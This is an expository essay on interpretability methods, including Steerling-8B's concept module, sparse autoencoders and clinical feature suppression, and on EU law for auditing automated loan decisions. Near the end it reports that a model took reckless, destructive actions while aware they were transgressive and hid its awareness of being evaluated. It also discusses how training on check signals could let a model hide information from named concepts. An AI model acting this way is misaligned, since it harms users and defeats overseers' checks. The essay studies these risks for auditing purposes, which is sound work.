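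The exact arithmetic also covers only one word at a time. Once the model has written "approve" instead of "refuse", it computes every later word from a different text.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five conditions. The table matches these conditions to the premises of the accountability argument.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest premise |
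|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output | Mediation |
| Agreement | The contributions predict what happens when someone changes a variable | Use |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the kind of change being made | Use |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its variable holds | Meaning |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Mediation |

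The first two hold exactly for edits to the concept module, because the output score is a plain sum. Validity is the reason for choosing a diffusion model. Tokens are hidden throughout its training, so when an auditor hides a phrase in the letter, the model receives a familiar kind of input. An ordinary language model has not learned to treat a blank as missing information.

Coverage and Interpretation are hard to satisfy together because unknown concepts start without names. If unknown concepts count towards coverage, each one needs an accurate description to satisfy Interpretation. Otherwise, coverage has to be calculated from the named concepts alone.

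None of the five conditions corresponds to Separation. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also holds information about gender. This variable violates Interpretation, even though its contributions still predict exactly what an edit will do. But if the information about gender is in the residual instead, the model can meet all five conditions as long as the residual is small enough. An auditor who sets a named gender concept to 0 will then measure only part of gender's effect.

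### Measuring interpretability as models grow

One might expect larger networks to get better at evading a bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tested this on diffusion models and on ordinary next-word predictors, training each kind with and without the concept module. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. At each of four computing budgets, the researchers trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted a curve

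$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A more negative $\alpha$ means that extra computing reduces the loss faster.

For next-word predictors, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times as much computing cut the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, $\alpha$ was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. Madsen and colleagues don't claim from these results that models with concepts improve faster. They think the smallest models did unusually badly because the concept module made up as much as 89% of their parameters, which makes the later improvement look steeper. In Steerling-8B the module's share is about 4%.

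The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with size, but only over a limited range of computing budgets. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computing, but the budgets they list range from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and its loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 predicted by the better of two extrapolations.

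They also tracked four measures of interpretability. All four improved with computing on both kinds of model.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from small models | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

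**Concept loss** is the training loss of the same name, measured on new text. The value of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The annotator assigned about eight concepts to each of its test chunks. If that is typical, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, gives more informative evidence. When one text contains a concept and another doesn't, the model scores the first higher for that concept 96.2% of the time. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of accuracy stayed flat as models grew, so whether detection improves with size depends on the measure.

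**Independence loss** is likewise the training loss on new text. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B's loss of 1.55 was better than the predicted 2.16. But they also fitted a second formula, which treats model size and amount of data separately and fits the small models better. It predicted 0.62, so by that standard the known and unknown parts are much more entangled than expected. Training the model to follow instructions then raised the loss to 2.86, and most users would use that version.

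**Concept contribution** is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts of either kind:

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

For "refuse" in the loan example, the known concepts contribute 2.1 in total, the unknown ones 0.5 and the residual 0.3, which gives 0.90. The result would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 2.5, with the same residual. Steerling-8B's 0.876 therefore counts known and unknown concepts together and does not measure the share of the prediction that comes from named concepts. An auditor needs that share most, but none of the four measures gives it.

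Evidence on how much the residual matters is mixed. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. However, in a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues found that training without a residual reduced capability so much that they kept the residual. Ismail and colleagues described a design with no residual.

**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's direction favours suitable words. Mistral-Small receives the concept's name and the tokens its direction promotes most, and rates how well they match. A 3 means that some tokens are relevant but many aren't, and a 4 means a good match with minor noise. The rating tests what a concept makes the model write, but not what activates it. A concept called "missed payments" could promote all the right words and still activate on any letter with a worried tone.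 An auditor who took that activation to mean the applicant had missed payments would be misled.

No single way of dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text was best on all four measures. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the two parts more independent, while more training text improved alignment.

### Changing what the model writes

Late in Steerling-8B's main training, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the code in its middle layers, then checked whether it wrote about that concept. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, and most of these were rare. Training had not included such additions, so this was a failure of Validity.

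The final stage of training therefore included short periods that taught the model to respond. The researchers compared the model before and after this stage on 72 concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how clearly the concept appeared. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are high, rose from 1.02 to 1.15. But naming the concept in the prompt, without intervening inside the model, had already achieved 1.16 before the extra training, so on this test the concept module gave no more control than prompting.

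Guide Labs' best-known result, reported in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concerns harmful requests on topics such as weapons and self-harm, to which the base model gave a harmful answer 80% of the time. Suppressing the concepts responsible and copying in the activation pattern for the sentence "I cannot help with that" reduced that rate to 29%. Guide Labs says this works better than training on 10,000 corrected examples, but the comparison model was a version of LLaMA-8B, so the difference may come from the models rather than the methods.

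The drop shows that the concept variables strongly affect the output, but it's weaker evidence that they explain the harmful answers. Copying in the pattern of a refusal could stop almost any answer, whatever caused it, and Guide Labs doesn't report how often the edited model refused harmless requests.

The same post also matches outputs to similar passages in the training data and describes these passages as the sources of the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues are more careful, saying that the search finds passages the model represents similarly but doesn't show that they caused the output.

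### The price in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8%. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below that average, which Madsen and colleagues describe as "within approximately 10%". It scores slightly higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, and 8 to 16 percentage points lower than the other four.

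The gap is wider after instruction training. Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while LLaDA, LLaMA3 and OLMo 2 average between 51.7% and 55.4%. Only LLaMA2 scores lower, at 27.9%.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the concepts. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and Madsen and colleagues admit to mistakes that had little to do with interpretability. They masked too much of the text late in training, which reduced the model's general knowledge, and they included too little mathematics and code. The final training stage partly corrected these problems, raising the score on school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%. An otherwise identical model, trained on the same data without the concept module, would isolate the module's effect. Madsen and colleagues trained such counterparts in their scaling study, but only for models smaller than Steerling-8B.

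### Smaller bottlenecks for sorting text

Auditors often need to examine a model with a single job, such as flagging abusive comments, and a short list of concepts may be enough for that. Concept bottleneck large language models, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, use such lists. Madsen and colleagues say that ChatGPT helped write the lists for sorting film and business reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. They rate the lists highly but consider them far too narrow for a general language model.

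*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) does not use a list of concepts. It attaches small extra networks, called adapters, to several layers of an existing transformer. Each adapter turns the layer's code into a few concept values, and learned gates let some of these through. The final classifier predicts from summaries of the values that pass. The transformer's layers still pass ordinary codes to one another, so the computation goes through the named variables only at the last step.

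Training uses no concept labels. It rewards accuracy on the task and discourages adapters from storing the same information twice. Afterwards, a language model proposes a name for each concept from the phrases that activate it most, and a further check tests whether the phrases support the name. Naming concepts after training, the reverse of the order used for Steerling-8B, avoids the need for a trillion labelled tokens, but an auditor can't ask in advance for a part that represents sex. Ranjbar and colleagues also warn that some concepts may have no clear name.

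The cost in accuracy depended on the task:

- In detecting toxic comments, the adapters stayed close to ModernBERT, the same kind of transformer without the concept restriction.
- In recognising fine-grained emotions, they did worse than an unrestricted model, RoBERTa, especially on rare emotions. Starting from a transformer already trained for the task, and keeping it fixed, removed much of the gap.
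- In sorting news articles, they were competitive with the models of Sun and colleagues.
- In predicting a missing verb from a full vocabulary, the version without concepts remained better.

The last result suggests that a few concepts are enough to choose among a handful of categories but not among all the words of a language. Steerling-8B's much larger concept library has to support the second task.

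Ranjbar and colleagues also tested whether the classifier relies on its concepts. They removed the concepts that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. Targeted removal had a strong effect relative to random removal, even in the verb task.

The gap between the effects of targeted and random removal shows how far a prediction rests on a few concepts, which matters to someone who has to read them. Suppose a classifier adds up ten concept contributions that total 3.0. If three concepts contribute 1.0 each and the others nothing, removing the top three lowers the total by 3.0, while removing three at random lowers it by 0.9 on average. If all ten contribute 0.3, both methods lower it by 0.9. In a classifier that only adds contributions, targeted removal never lowers the total by less than random removal does on average. The gap doesn't show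 that the concepts' names are right, and Ranjbar and colleagues don't claim that it does.

A similar control for harmful requests would suppress random concepts of the same strength. If Steerling-8B's rate of harmful answers then stayed at around 80%, the drop from suppressing the chosen concepts would be much stronger evidence that those concepts had produced the harmful answers.

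## What named concepts leave unexplained in large models

A language model that decides on a loan can base its decision on almost anything in the applicant's letter. This raises four objections to explaining the decision with named concepts: nobody can list every relevant factor in advance, a concept's contribution doesn't explain why the concept was active, a long chain of reasoning involves more than its individual words, and training on labels may produce explanations that only look right.

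### Factors that nobody listed

Even a concept library as large as Steerling-8B's will miss some influences on open-ended text. For example, a model might react to a letter because the letter resembles a template that fraudsters use. Steerling-8B also has unlabelled concepts, which follow a 2024 design that Madsen and colleagues describe. These can keep such information in the model, but someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

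Sparse autoencoders take this approach further and use no labels at all. They also work on models that developers trained without any concepts. A sparse autoencoder takes a code $h$ from one layer, turns it into a much longer list $z$, and rebuilds the code from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Each remaining entry, or feature, scales its own direction in the code, and the sum of these scaled directions approximates $h$. The method assumes that a network gives each property a direction and uses only a few at a time, which lets it store more properties than its code has numbers. A language model can then name each feature from the passages that activate it most.

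Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions. They built artificial codes, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the codes, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A sparse autoencoder is therefore most likely to miss rare factors, such as an unusual reason for refusing a loan.

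Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while keeping some parts random. In one version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A language model described each feature, and a second one used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. The restricted version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The restricted version also did about as well as the fully trained one at editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

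The restricted version still leaves plenty of room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. In Gemma's code of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Decoders that stayed completely random did worse on the editing test, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not sparse autoencoders as such. For an auditor, this means a description can accurately predict when a feature activates even if the feature isn't a unit of the model's own computation.

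Two auditors may also find different features in the same model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The table includes some of the other kinds of sparse autoencoder they compared on the same layer.

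| Kind of sparse autoencoder | Active features | Variation explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| Fixed number active | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| Fixed number active | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| Fixed number active | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

In sparse autoencoders that fix the number of active features, raising that number improved reconstruction but left fewer stable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper fall, from about 64% of features stable with 64 active to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also reports that six statistics from a single run can identify the stable features fairly well, ranking a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time.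 An auditor therefore might not need to train dozens of sparse autoencoders to find out which features to trust.

Unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. They are active less often than stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. This still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Many unstable features responded only to fragments of words.

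The unstable features from different runs also covered nearly the same region of the code. This looks like the rotation problem from the pose and lighting example, where two codes describe the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data where 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. In such cases, an auditor can trust that the model uses the plane, but not the axis names from a single run.

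Stability can also reveal a failure that naming tests miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The feature descriptions still scored well, but few of the features recurred from run to run. An auditor should therefore ask for both a good description and evidence of recurrence.

Another approach learns the unlabelled concepts by answering questions about the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) reduces each code in a version of Llama-3.1-8B to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model receives only these concepts and answers questions about the first. In one example, the first model had received a hint that the user was male, and the second had to identify which sex the first was assuming. The relevant concepts included ones described as the name "Luis" and the word "Jeff",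 which an auditor searching the descriptions for "sex" or "male" would have missed.

Huang and colleagues can trace any answer back to a few concepts, but the second model produces those answers. The first model doesn't compute its decisions from the 16 concepts, so Mediation fails. For example, when the first model refused harmful requests, the reason in its output was usually the user's safety, while the reason in the second model's output was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which makes the second explanation plausible, but showing that liability caused the refusals would require changing those concepts inside the first model.

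### Suppressing unwanted features in a hospital model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use sparse autoencoder features to change what a classifier relies on. The classifier uses a patient's intensive care discharge note to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. These notes contain templates, separators and stock phrases that may correlate with death at one hospital but not at another.

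1. Mu and Chen train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on one layer of an existing clinical language model.
2. Gemini, a Google language model, reads the ten passages that activate each feature most. It describes the feature and judges whether it is an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and whether it has anything to do with mortality.
3. A feature goes on the suppression list only if three separate runs of Gemini all classify it as an artefact unrelated to mortality.
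4. Mu and Chen subtract the listed features from the layer's code and train the later layers on the result.

If $A$ is the suppression list and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the new code is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in A} z_j d_j.$$

Everything that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the code. This protects medical information, but it also leaves any traces of the artefacts that the autoencoder missed, which later layers can still learn to use.

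Mu and Chen measured how often the classifier gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. With ClinicalBERT, the smaller of two language models, suppression raised this from 83.2% to 85.8% in the best configuration. Deleting visible artefacts from the notes before training raised it almost as much, to 85.5%, but was less reliable elsewhere. Suppression improved the ranking in five of the eight main configurations and made it slightly worse in the other three.

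A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the names are useful. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality features in ClinicalBERT. Blocking the artefact features improved the predictions, and blocking the mortality features made them worse. If the names had been arbitrary, blocking either group should have had a similar effect.

The finished classifier also comes with a score for how much each feature contributed to a patient's predicted risk. Because the later layers are not linear, the score is an approximation based on how the output responds to small changes. On 30 notes, its ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking obtained by removing them one at a time. Palliative care and worsening lung disease were among the features that raised the predicted risk most, while the ability to walk independently lowered it. Another influential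 feature was described as "discharge mentions", which could reflect a patient's recovery or the way someone wrote the note.

No doctor has checked the descriptions or the suppression list. Mu and Chen acknowledge that features classified as artefacts may also carry medical or demographic information. The main reason for suppressing the artefacts was to help the classifier perform better on other hospitals' templates, but all the notes came from one institution, so the results don't show whether it would.

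### Why a concept was active

Steerling-8B's named concepts come after the transformer and just before the output layer. In the earlier loan example, the auditor could see that "missed payments" added 1.6 to the score for "refuse", but not why the concept's activation was 0.8. The letter may have mentioned missed payments, or the transformer may have inferred them from a career break, and the contribution to the score would be the same in both cases.

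The best reply is that an auditor can trace the concept back to the letter. Steerling-8B is trained to handle hidden text, so the auditor can hide a phrase and measure the change in the concept's activation instead of the change in the output. If hiding the sentence about parental leave lowers the activation of "missed payments" from 0.8 to 0.3, then that sentence affected the decision through that concept.

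This method identifies the evidence but not the steps between the evidence and the concept. To examine those steps, an auditor must find features in earlier layers, change them and observe the effects further on. In the experiment with labelled sentences described earlier, Mueller and colleagues tested how cleanly this can be done. They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels. They also varied how often pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data.

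The probes tracked the labelled concepts better than the sparse autoencoders did until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9. Labels are therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

The sparse autoencoders' features mostly responded to one concept each, yet raising one feature also changed other concepts. The earlier comparison of intended and unintended effects is a measure called selectivity:

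$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|}.$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of concept $j$ from raising the feature for concept $i$. Suppose raising the feature for past tense increases the log-odds of past tense by 2, and those of passive voice, positive sentiment and science by 1 each. The selectivity is then 2/3, or 0.67.

A companion measure, independence, divides the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the combined effect of the other concepts' features on it. Average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so the other features together usually moved a concept more than its own feature did, though a few concepts scored above 1. A low score can result from many small effects, because the measure adds up the effects of several other features.

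Features that tracked concepts well were not necessarily good for changing them. One kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was among the best sparse autoencoders at tracking concepts, but its average selectivity was only 0.29 to 0.50. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier work in which the features that detect a concept in the input were almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. If that holds more generally, a feature that accurately detects parental leave may not be the one through which parental leave affects a decision.

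The effects of two features nevertheless added up almost perfectly. In the example, if raising the science feature alone increases the log-odds of past tense by 0.5 and raising the other feature alone increases them by 2, raising both increases them by 2.5. The total is easy to predict even though each feature affects several concepts. The exact addition of contributions in Steerling-8B's last step is therefore no evidence that its concepts are separate.

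### Decisions that take thousands of words

A model that reasons before it answers, or looks up records and acts on what it finds, may write thousands of tokens before reaching a decision. Madsen and colleagues can attribute any group of generated tokens to concepts. This is reasonable for a finished text because, in a model that writes one token at a time, the log-probability of the whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

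But a decision also depends on text that the model might have written instead. Suppose a model reviews an application at length and, early on, may write "her income looks unstable". An active parental leave concept raises the probability of this sentence from 0.2 to 0.6. The model refuses the loan 90% of the time after writing the sentence and 30% of the time otherwise. The probability of refusal is then

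$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

with the concept active, and $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$ without it. Parental leave has therefore raised the probability of refusal by 24 percentage points. By the time the model writes "refuse", however, the parental leave concept may be inactive, and the explanation of that word will point to unstable income.

An auditor can measure the concept's whole effect by suppressing it from the start and letting the model complete the review many times. With 100 runs with the concept suppressed and 100 without, the difference between the refusal rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an effect of 24 points would be clear. This answers the objection well because it doesn't depend on adding up thousands of small explanations. But it takes a lot of computation, and it shows how the concept affects the refusal rate,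 not whether it decided the one review that the applicant wants to contest. The auditor also has to suspect that parental leave matters before running the test.

Developers of the most capable models use interpretability for narrower questions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model and its safety tests, Anthropic (February 2026) describes experiments with three interpretability methods in its alignment assessment. The assessment covers behaviour such as sabotage and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

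- Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal codes, much like the second model of Huang and colleagues.
- Attribution graphs map how features in one layer influence features in later layers and the output.
- Sparse autoencoder features show which properties are active in a given code.

None of these methods requires building named concepts into the model. In a later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, an auditor can rule out a simple misunderstanding, but still doesn't know why the model went ahead.

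Reading Mythos 5's written reasoning isn't enough to answer that question either. Anthropic describes this reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and reports that the model doesn't always put into words its awareness that it may be under evaluation.

### Training the explanation itself

Steerling-8B's training rewards it for matching concept labels. After Guide Labs released the model, a forum user objected that the training could make it appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The user called the approach "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to check it. A model trained this way may learn to pass the check without having the property the check is meant to detect.

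The additive structure addresses the part of the objection about causal effect. Deleting a concept from the concept module changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, so the concept can't be just a label shown beside a decision the model made some other way.

However, exact addition doesn't show that the concept's name is right, because the activation may contain information the name doesn't cover, as in the leaky bottlenecks described earlier. It also doesn't show that the concept was activated before the decision was made. The transformer's layers might compute a refusal from the parental leave and then activate "missed payments", because refusals and missed payments often occur together in the training texts. Deleting the concept would still change the score by exactly the predicted amount, but the auditor would have the wrong reason for the refusal.

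An auditor can test whether the model's "missed payments" concept also responds to parental leave by giving the model pairs of letters that describe the same payment record, only one of which mentions leave. If the concept is more active for the letter that mentions leave, its activation depends on more than missed payments. The test is easier with letters than with bank transactions, because a person can add or remove a sentence about leave without changing the rest.

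The comparison with the forbidden technique applies only partly to Steerling-8B. Its labels describe what a text is about, so training rewards the model for recognising topics and does not reward it for hiding information. The risk would be greater if a developer penalised the model whenever a particular concept, such as discrimination, became active. Training could then reduce the penalty by moving the same information into the unknown concepts. The additive structure would still show the information's exact contribution, but no longer under that concept's name. Mu and Chen's method avoids this problem because they freeze the sparse autoencoder and all the layers below it, so training can't move information out of the features they suppress.

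## What an accountability audit needs besides a readable code

The Use premise is that reading or changing the parts of a code answers an audit's questions. People interpret the earlier questions about use, proxies, a changed attribute and other causes differently. A refused applicant wants the bank's reasons. An equality body wants to know whether the bank treats women worse than men. A regulator may want to know whether a developer has kept a promise, such as that its model ignores sex or won't help anyone build a weapon.

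A separated code is most useful to the applicant. If the other premises hold, it shows her how much each factor contributed to the refusal and which changes would have reversed it.

The equality body needs many decisions, and it can count approvals by sex without any code. The code helps it explain a gap once it has found one. If the bank adds up parts $z_i$ with fixed weights $w_i$, the gap between the average scores of men and women is

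$$\sum_i w_i\,(\bar{z}_{i,\text{men}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{women}}).$$

Suppose the weight on sex is 0, men and women have equal debt on average, and men average 0.2 higher on income and 0.1 higher on payment record, each with a weight of 1. Men's average score is then 0.3 higher, and two thirds of that gap comes through income. The auditing body still needs data from outside the code to find out whether men's payment records really are better. It also has to settle the legal question of whether the bank may rely on income. If the bank uses an ordinary network, the body can use a disentangled influence audit to look for proxies for sex from outside the network.

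The code helps the regulator least. The regulator can easily check that the weight on sex is 0, but if the bank also promised to test for proxies, only the bank's records can show whether it did so and how it responded to the results. A code can even give false comfort about harmful abilities, because an inactive concept for weapons shows only that the model isn't using it now, and the ability may still be there. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites experiments in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

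### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

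The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used, and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

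These duties concern automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and that a 2023 judgment extended this to credit scores on which a third party "draws strongly". A bank therefore can't avoid the rules by buying its scores from another company. It is less clear how much independent judgement a loan officer must exercise before a decision falls outside them.

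Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions made with more human involvement. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 86*), it applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

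Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 isn't in those sections, and the amendments don't give it a new date. Steptoe, another law firm, also reads the amendments as leaving the dates of all other obligations unchanged.

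Two features of the amended Act could still delay the right. First, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, so a bank could argue that no system is high-risk under Article 86 until those rules apply. Second, the amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to these systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, Article 111(2) would let a private bank keep an old network unchanged and owe no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027. The GDPR's duties don't depend on any of these dates.

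### Whether a list of contributions would be enough

For the original loan decision, the list would be income +0.2, debt −0.5, payment record +0.5 and sex −0.3. It is short and in plain words, so it comes much closer than an algorithm would to what the Court described. It also seems a good start on the "main elements" of Article 86.

However, the Court's test is about personal data, and the applicant's data are a year of transactions and a letter. "Payment record" is the network's summary of those data. The bank would also have to explain which transactions produced the value of 0.5, and which different payments would have changed it. Under Article 86, it would have to explain the system's role too, for example whether a loan officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it, which a list of concepts can't show.

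For a language model, the list of contributions may be far too long. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts at each position, so a 500-token recommendation could involve 80,000 contributions. If an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough, a list that long probably isn't either, so somebody would have to select the contributions that matter.

Neither Article 86 nor the Court's summary specifies how many elements count as the main ones, how accurate their values must be, or whether part of a score may come from unnamed variables. The words "actually applied" favour a code that meets the Mediation premise over a simple model fitted afterwards to imitate the network, but they don't clearly rule out a good approximation. The headnote to the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided"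 among the issues in the case, so an explanation supplied by the company can still be challenged.

### Explanations from a party with an interest

Bordt and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods let the bank pick whichever explanation suits it. A separated code leaves the bank less choice, because the contributions follow from the weights, but the bank can still choose how to present those contributions.

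For example, it can code sex as 1 for men and 0 for women instead of the reverse, change the weight from −0.3 to 0.3, and subtract 0.3 from everyone's score. The applicant's explanation then changes as follows.

| | Women coded 1 | Men coded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and payment record together | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sex | −0.3 | 0 |
| Fixed amount for every applicant | 0 | −0.3 |
| Score | −0.1 | −0.1 |

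Both versions give every applicant the same score, but in the second, the applicant's sex seems not to have lowered hers. A regulator could prevent this discrepancy by requiring banks to measure contributions against the average applicant. If half the applicants are women, her sex then contributes −0.15 under either coding.

Changing the sex value raises her score by 0.3 under both codings, so an intervention avoids this problem. But the bank can still choose which interventions to report. She would have received the loan if her debt value had been 0.1 lower, if her income value had been 0.1 higher, or if she had been recorded as a man. All three statements are true, and the bank will probably tell her about the debt. A rule requiring banks to report the effect of changing each legally protected attribute would remove that choice.

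Bordt and colleagues also point out that an algorithm has only coarse and incomplete information about the world, which limits the terms available for any explanation. With a separated code, many of those terms come from the bank's choice of labels.

### What the auditor has to verify

An auditor can't take the bank's word that the code is sound. Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

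- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and see its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the codes inside the network.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and allows the auditor to retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, computer code and results of the developer's own tests.

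The auditor first has to establish that the audited model is the one the bank uses, since a bank could submit a clean network for inspection and make its decisions with another. This check requires black-box access to the working system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes such access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

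For example, the auditor could collect a random sample of past decisions from applicants and run the same applications through the audited copy. If the copy and the bank's network disagree on a share $p$ of all applications, the chance of finding no disagreement among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 applications and $p = 0.01$, that chance is about 5%. A perfect match on 300 applications is good evidence that the systems disagree on less than about 1%. At a bank with 100,000 applicants a year, that could still be up to 1,000 people. The auditor should also compare stored codes, because two networks can reach the same decisions through different codes, and should repeat the test whenever the bank updates its network.

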